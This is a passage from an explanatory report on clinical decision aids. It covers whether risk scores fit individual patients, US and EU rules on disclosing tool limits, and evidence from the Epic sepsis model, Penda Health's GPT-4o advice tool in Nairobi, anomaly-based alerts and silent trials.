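2. It confirms that her age, sex, country, diagnoses and race are all on file.
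3. It compares her age with the range. She is 58, so she passes.
4. It compares her diagnoses with the exclusions and finds atrial fibrillation on both lists.
5. It looks up her country, sex and recorded race. The first two are represented, but the data included nobody recorded as Asian.
6. It writes a flag with the reasons.

The flag could be:

> This score may not fit her. The researchers excluded people with atrial fibrillation, which she has, and their data included nobody recorded as Asian. Atrial fibrillation raises the risk of stroke, so the score may underestimate her risk. PREVENT replaced this score in March 2026. I recommend checking whether PREVENT covers her before using either score.

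The first five steps need only simple comparisons. Writing the third sentence of the flag takes medical knowledge, which a language model could supply. The software also has to treat the fields differently, because an exclusion or an age limit marks where the evidence stops, but the share of women or Black participants does not show how accurate the score was for them. A better record would add the score's calibration for each group.

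### Where the check fails

The simplest failure is missing data. If the woman is new to the clinic, her list of diagnoses may be blank, and software that reads a blank as "no atrial fibrillation" will not flag her. It should report that her atrial fibrillation status is unknown. But if the check needs five facts and each is independently missing for 5% of patients, about 23% of patients (1 − 0.95⁵) will lack at least one. Issuing a warning for every such patient would soon produce the alert overload described earlier.

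Race fields can be wrong because staff may fill them in by looking at the patient, as they did in the study behind the MDRD equation. Even an accurate entry can be too broad. According to the 2013 guideline, its equations may underestimate risk in people of South Asian ancestry and overestimate it in people of East Asian ancestry, so "Asian" in the woman's record doesn't show whether her score is likely to be too low or too high.

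Checking recorded fields can't reveal a difference that nobody recorded. Few participants were taking statins, the standard cholesterol drugs, when they enrolled in these studies, but many of today's patients take them. A program that compares fields won't infer this change in treatment from the enrolment years, even though the record includes them. It is also too late to add skin tone to old oximeter records that lack it.

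Strict limits also create false precision. The program would flag a woman of 80 but not one of 79, although the score is unlikely to become unreliable suddenly at 80. Someone also has to keep the record up to date, because a copy last updated in 2025 would not list a successor to the score published later.

### The US disclosure rule and its withdrawal

Since January 2025, US rules have required something close to such a record for predictive tools supplied with certified electronic health record software. The federal Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs the certification programme. Certification is voluntary, but more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based doctors use certified products, according to National Law Review.

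ONC (2024) required developers that supplied a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, to give users 31 "source attributes". According to Nonalgorithmic's essay on the rule, *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these include who built and paid for the tool, its intended population, its known limits, its training data, and how well it performed in validation. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) also lists out-of-scope uses. The information had to be in plain language, so it suited a human reader better than a program like the one above, although a language model could read it.

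ONC is ending the requirement under its final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), published on 28 October 2026. The source attributes and the developers' duty to manage the risks of these tools both end on 28 December. ONC had proposed removing 34 of the programme's 60 criteria and removed only 14, but it still dropped the disclosure requirement, which most public comments on the subject had asked it to keep.

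When the agency proposed the change, it cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. In the final rule, Nonalgorithmic reports, it argued that clinicians rarely opened the labels, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and anti-discrimination law. The government expects to save $1.55 billion from the rule as a whole.

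### What anti-discrimination law and the FDA require

The anti-discrimination rule, 45 CFR 92.210, bars hospitals, clinics and other health programmes that receive federal money from discriminating through "patient care decision support tools", a term that covers simple calculators and paper flowcharts as well as AI. Since May 2025 these programmes have also had to make reasonable efforts to find tools whose inputs measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. Nonalgorithmic treated the rule as still in force in November 2026.

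This duty would lead a hospital to the race term in the 2009 kidney equation. It also covers many other tools, because most risk scores use age or sex. But it has hospitals look for risky tools by checking the inputs, not who was tested. They could therefore miss a model that uses SpO2 and no demographic details, even though oximeter errors vary with skin colour. The general ban on discrimination would still apply to that model. The rule also does not require developers to tell hospitals anything. When ONC's requirement ends, hospitals will still have to look for these risks but will lose a guaranteed source of information about them.

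The FDA's guidance on clinical decision support software, revised in January 2026, comes closer to addressing whether a rule fits the patient. Under a 2016 law, some software for clinicians does not count as a medical device if it meets certain conditions, including that clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The guidance recommends that developers of such software describe the data behind it well enough for clinicians to judge whether the data represent their own patients. It also recommends telling users about missing or unexpected inputs, which is part of what a flag does.

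These are recommendations, and developers can satisfy the law in other ways. The FDA does not normally review exempt software, so nobody at the agency checks the description before a hospital starts using the tool. ONC's argument that the FDA is responsible for safety is therefore weak for these tools. Nonalgorithmic notes that many tools in health record systems fall outside the FDA's device review.

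### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has stricter written requirements. For high-risk systems, which include many AI medical devices, Article 10 requires training, validation and test data to be relevant and sufficiently representative of the people the system will be used on. The data must also reflect the place and setting of use, as far as the intended purpose requires. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to include, where appropriate, the system's performance for specific groups and information about the datasets.

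Under the EU AI Act, a developer that trained a sepsis model in one country and sold it across Europe would have to consider whether the data suit the other countries and tell hospitals the model's limits. The Act does not require the software to check each patient against those limits. It also does little to regulate ordinary calculators, because a formula that people wrote and a computer only executes generally does not count as AI.

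The duties for AI in medical devices do not apply yet. The Act set them to start in August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to August 2028. In December 2025, it separately proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where most of these duties do not apply directly.

### Who reads the label

ONC is probably right that few clinicians open a label while treating a patient. Specialists made the same objection to longer package inserts for pulse oximeters. A doctor with a few minutes per patient won't have time to check 31 attributes against each one.

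Nonalgorithmic replies that clinicians were never the labels' main readers. Hospital committees use the labels to decide whether to buy a tool, and can later compare its performance with what the developer promised. Some public comments on ONC's proposal made the same point. This answers the objection about bedside reading but does not show that committees caught many mismatches this way. The requirement had been in force for less than two years when ONC withdrew it.

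The essay also describes a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, but the approval rate was 84% after clinicians reviewed them. The public learned this because the government had kept records and a campaign group sued to obtain them. The example supports monitoring tools in use more than it supports labels, since a description of the training data would not have shown how often reviewers would overrule the AI.

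From 28 December, a US hospital that wants the source attributes will have to ask for them. Nonalgorithmic advises requiring them in the purchase contract and requesting them again with every update. A large hospital group can probably insist on this, but a small rural hospital may have to accept whatever the developer offers, even though its patients are often the least like those in the training data. Hospitals that negotiate could also ask for the age limits, exclusions and group results as structured data. A program could then check every patient against them, even if no one opened the label.

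## Evidence from working hospitals and clinics

A product label describes how a decision aid performed before a hospital installed it, so researchers have to study separately how it performs in use. No published clinical trial appears to have counted how often a decision aid correctly warned that a standard rule did not fit the patient. Existing studies mainly measured how accurate an aid was at a new hospital, how many errors clinicians made with it, and whether they followed its advice.

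### The Epic sepsis model

In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes the record software in many US hospitals, released a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. Hundreds of hospitals installed it. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on their own patients. Its AUROC was 0.63, and it missed about two-thirds of sepsis cases. Across several such tests, the AUROC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

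One possible cause is that the model used antibiotic orders as a predictor (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*). A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so a score that rises afterwards helps little. Epic released a second version in 2022 to address such problems, and hospitals can adjust it using their own past records. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 organisations were still using the original.

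Wong and colleagues tested the second version on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, each of which had adjusted it to its own patients. For each system, they chose the alert threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | Patients with sepsis | AUROC | Alert threshold (score out of 100) | Alerted patients who developed sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
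| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version outperformed the original at every site, but at least 74% of the patients it flagged did not develop sepsis. The same score also meant different things at different sites, even after local adjustment. A score of 20 would trigger an alert in Michigan but not at the other three systems. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases.

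These figures leave out some of the patients who fell ill fastest. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from a patient's first hour if there was no blood count yet, because such scores had proved unstable. This is a simple and sensible form of abstention, but it excluded 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the hospital.

The researchers also compared the model's performance by age, sex, race and ethnicity, and found that performance was closely related to how common sepsis was. This kind of comparison can reveal a group for which the model performs poorly, but it does not flag individual patients for a doctor.

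### AI tools away from home

The accuracy of other AI tools also seems to depend on where clinics use them. *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models* (Chen, Li and Lin, 2026) reviewed 171 studies of models that had regulatory approval or were already in clinical use. The studies covered 209,772 patients, and most of the models read scans or other diagnostic images. The models were right 82.9% of the time in the city or country where they were developed, compared with 77.3% for clinicians judging the same cases. Elsewhere, the models were right 74.1% of the time and clinicians 76.3%, a difference that could be due to chance.

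The models were therefore almost nine percentage points less accurate at new sites than at the sites where they were developed, while the clinicians were only one point less accurate. We would expect this if the models had trouble with unfamiliar patients. But the results from the original and new sites come from different studies of different models and diseases, so the tasks at the new sites may have suited AI less well.

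A new city is also a crude proxy for a mismatch, because a patient can be unusual in the model's original city or typical in a distant one. The results by race are even weaker, because Chen and colleagues inferred race from the patient's country when a study did not report it. They excluded 339 of 510 otherwise eligible studies because they lacked information about the patients or the model's performance. Their search ended in January 2024, so the review provides little evidence about language models.

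About 95% of the patient groups came from high-income or upper-middle-income countries, and none came from low-income ones. In the studies from lower-middle-income countries, clinicians were right more often than the models (82.2% compared with 76.7%), but there were too few of these studies to draw a conclusion.

### A language model in Nairobi

One of the largest tests of a language model in routine care took place at Penda Health, which runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's internship. In February 2024 Penda introduced AI Consult, which sends the clinician's notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o and returns advice.

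In the first version of the tool, clinicians clicked a button to ask for advice. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), Kenyan doctors reviewed 1,469 visits from July to September 2024 and judged that 99% of the advice agreed with local guidelines. But the model missed a clear mismatch between a standard rule and the patient when it called an oxygen saturation of 95% abnormal. Nairobi is about 1,800 metres above sea level, where thinner air makes slightly lower readings normal. The model also read a clinician's "FGC", short for "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision".

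Penda adapted the second version more closely to its clinics. It runs automatically as the clinician writes, and shows green for no concern, yellow for a moderate one and red for a serious one. The clinician has to acknowledge a red alert before continuing, but may ignore its advice. Penda instructed the model with a summary of relevant guidelines, details about its clinics, and examples of what should be red, yellow or green. After testing, staff stopped the model from asking for tests the clinics did not have. They also relaxed its standard for a complete medical history, which had been setting off too many red alerts.

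*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without this version between January and April 2025. Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. Those with the tool handled 20,589 visits, and those without it handled 18,990. A panel of 108 doctors, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, rated a random sample of 5,666 visits. The table covers the main study period, which followed a month of practice. The last two columns are calculated from the published reductions.

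| Type of error | Relative reduction with the tool (95% confidence interval) | Visits with an error, without the tool | Visits with an error, with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical history | 32% (22–41%) | 28% | 19% |
| Tests ordered | 10% (1–19%) | 35% | 31% |
| Diagnosis | 16% (7–24%) | 35% | 29% |
| Treatment | 13% (7–18%) | 57% | 49% |

Raters judged that even with the tool, about half of visits had a treatment error. Two raters reviewing the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis, which is another reason to want independent confirmation.

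*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of patient outcomes that ran from April to July 2025. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients and randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult, which still ran on GPT-4o. The researchers counted treatment failures within 14 days, such as a return visit with unresolved symptoms, an emergency referral or a missed diagnosis. Failures occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

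The trial therefore rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. Expert reviewers did rate diagnoses and treatment plans as appropriate more often when clinicians had the tool. Better decisions may have made little difference to the main result because about 98% of patients in each group had no treatment failure.

Agweyu and colleagues tested whether effects differed by age, type of condition and time of the visit, but not whether they differed for patients whom the guidelines fit poorly. Only 136 of the 9,347 patients analysed were over 55, so the trial included few older people with several illnesses. An average result can also hide the few patients for whom a warning matters a great deal. In WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, a clinical officer says that without AI Consult she would have sent home an infant with a heart defect.

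### Other studies of language models in care

Three other recent studies had different aims, and none set out to test whether a tool notices patients whom a rule does not fit:

- Kuria, Kamau and colleagues (2026), in *Human-supervised, large language model-based clinical decision support aligned to national newborn protocols*, introduced a tool at two public health facilities in Kenya to help staff follow the national protocols. If researchers judge such a tool only by how closely staff follow the protocol, they will count a justified exception as a failure.
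- Menon, Shimelash and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the potential utility of large language models*, set out a plan to record community health workers' consultations in Rwanda and assess whether a model could help. The study is observational, so it cannot show whether the advice improves patients' health.
- *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) tested AI agents that help patients in the United States prepare for an appointment. It did not test advice to clinicians.

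Two reviews find that the wider evidence is limited. Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026) report that at least a quarter of the studies they reviewed had samples smaller than 30, and that language models outperformed humans in 33% of 1,046 direct comparisons. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found that models improved the quality of clinical documentation, but that factual error rates were still about 26% to 36%. They recommend larger trials in routine care and interfaces that show clinicians how uncertain the model is.

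### Alerts that discourage exceptions

Some alerts warn clinicians when they depart from usual care, which is the opposite of what a mismatch flag does. *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (Hauskrecht, Batal and colleagues, 2012) describes such a system, built from the records of 4,486 heart surgery patients treated at a hospital near Pittsburgh between 2002 and 2006.

For each of several hundred drugs and laboratory tests, a model learned how likely doctors were to order it for a patient in a given condition. The system then scored how unusual each decision was:

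anomaly score = 1 − P(y | x)

Here y is the doctor's decision, x is the patient's condition, and P(y | x) is the probability that doctors would make that decision for such a patient. The system calculated the score from the patient's condition before the decision and again from their condition a day later, then kept the lower score. This prevented alerts about decisions that made sense given the patient's condition a day later.

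Suppose 95% of similar patients receive heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots, but this patient does not. The first score is 1 − 0.05 = 0.95. By the next morning, her condition has changed, and only 60% of similar patients would receive heparin. The second score is 1 − 0.40 = 0.60, so the final alert score is 0.60.

Fifteen doctors reviewed 222 alerts, with three judging each one. At least two of the three found the alert useful in 121 cases (55%). The share rose from 25% for the weakest alerts to 66% for the strongest. Alerts about missing laboratory tests were useful more often (66%) than alerts about missing drugs (40%). These figures may not hold in daily use, because the researchers chose more of the strong alerts and favoured patients who had several.

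A decision can be unusual because it is a mistake or because the patient is an exception, and the score cannot distinguish between them. One alert recommended continuing heparin, which prevents clots, for a patient whom surgeons were taking back to the operating theatre because of persistent bleeding. The bleeding was recorded only in the written notes, which the system did not read. Another alert recommended stopping warfarin, which also prevents clots, because a blood test showed that the patient's blood was clotting too slowly by the usual standard. But the patient had a mechanical heart valve, and such patients need slower clotting than most.

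The doctors were right in both cases, but the alerts would have put pressure on them to change course. An experienced surgeon would probably dismiss such an alert, but a junior doctor on a night shift might give in, especially if the hospital tracks overrides. The alert is also strongest for the rarest exceptions, when the doctor has the fewest similar cases to cite. It is unknown how often this would happen in practice, because the reviewers assessed old records and no doctor received the alerts while treating a patient.

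Like the model trained on past kidney referrals, this system learns what doctors did but not whether patients benefited, so it can also reinforce an outdated rule. Kaul and Khurshid make a similar criticism of medical language models, which developers train on publications and guidelines but almost never on the results of real treatments.

The same method can support an exception if enough past patients needed one. *Conditional Outlier Detection for Clinical Alerting*, a shorter 2010 report on the same system, gives the example of a patient whose count of platelets, the cells that help blood clot, is falling after six days on heparin. Heparin can cause a dangerous reaction that lowers the count, and doctors normally order a test for it. If nobody has ordered one, the system raises an alert, which could lead the doctor to stop a drug that most heart surgery patients receive.

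### How clinicians respond to warnings

The high override rates described earlier do not show how many alerts were wrong. The Penda trial is better evidence because an expert panel judged both the advice and the clinicians' response. Of 1,000 red alerts, the panel rated 92% as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered their response justified in only 284 cases. Some of those were decisions to follow the advice, so 284 is not the number of justified exceptions.

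Clinicians can also trust advice too much. In the earlier safety review, Agweyu and colleagues found potentially harmful advice in 115 of the 1,469 visits, and clinicians included at least part of it in their final notes in 67 of those visits (58%). The clinicians' first notes contained a safety risk in 547 visits, and the tool helped to reduce the risk in only 118 of them (22%). The researchers concluded that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful advice than on helpful advice.

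Some of that difference may reflect inertia rather than trust. When the researchers re-examined the advice they had rated most harmful, they found that much of it was debatable and that most of the problems were omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment the clinician had already chosen. Clinicians can accept such an endorsement without changing anything. A mismatch flag is a kind of correction, and accepting it means changing the plan, so clinicians may ignore it even when they trust the tool.

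Training can reduce the share of visits that end with an unresolved red alert. When Penda introduced the second version of the tool, that share was 35% to 40%, whether or not the clinician could see the alerts. Penda then coached the clinicians who had the tool and showed them how they ranked against colleagues. Their rate fell to 20%, while the rate for the other clinicians stayed at about 40%.

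Rewarding staff for clearing every red alert could also push some of them to abandon a justified exception. In visits that ended with a red alert about treatment, the independent raters found a treatment error 68% of the time, but they saw no serious problem with the treatment in the remaining third or so. Asking for a brief reason when an alert stays red would let clinicians keep an unusual plan and give the clinic a record of where its rules do not fit.

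Making alerts more precise can reduce how many clinicians have to override. *The evidence for the effectiveness of safety alerts*, a 2013 review, describes a pharmacy system that warned about drugs for patients with poor kidney function. At first, 32% of its alerts were false. A year after the pharmacy introduced a separate kidney function cut-off for each drug, the share was 0.5%. The review also describes a trial that ended early because of false alerts, some of which wrongly identified patients as pregnant.

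### Silent trials

In a silent trial, a tool runs on real patients and stores its output, but the clinicians treating them do not see it. Researchers can then measure its accuracy without a wrong answer affecting anyone's care. Penda ran AI Consult silently for the clinicians without access to it, which showed how many of their visits would have ended with a red alert. The four US health systems kept Epic's original sepsis model running in the background after they switched versions, so Wong and colleagues could compare the two on the same patients.

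No published silent trial appears to have tested a flag for any of the mismatches described earlier, such as a leftover race adjustment, a falsely high oximeter reading, a shared troponin limit or a kidney drug beyond its guideline. A hospital could run one as follows:

1. Run the flag silently on all patients for a few months.
2. Have specialists review the flagged patients and a random sample of the others, without telling them which are which.
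3. Use a better measurement to check the flag where one exists, such as an arterial blood sample for an oximeter reading.
4. Calculate how many flags were right and estimate how many mismatches the tool missed.

Estimating sensitivity requires reviewing patients the tool did not flag, which takes a lot of work. Suppose the tool flags 650 of 10,000 patients, and specialists confirm a mismatch in 160 of them. They also review 500 of the other 9,350 patients and find 2 mismatches. At that rate, the tool missed about 37 mismatches in total (9,350 × 2/500), and its sensitivity is 160/(160 + 37), or 81%. But because the sample contained only two mismatches, the true number missed could be from about 5 to 135, for a sensitivity between 54% and 97%. Specialists could narrow this range by reviewing more records, particularly those that a statistical check marks as unusual.

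The hospital would also need to decide in advance what to do if a reviewer finds that a patient is in immediate danger. Reviewing the records promptly would let someone contact the treating doctor.

A silent trial cannot show whether clinicians would act on a flag or whether patients would benefit. To find out, the hospital could randomly choose which flags to display. A trial of all patients would have to be very large because mismatches are uncommon. Even for AI Consult, which checks every visit, Agweyu and colleagues report an estimate that detecting modest differences in rare outcomes such as death would take more than 100,000 patients. A trial limited to flagged patients could be much smaller, particularly if it first measured whether doctors ordered the recommended test.
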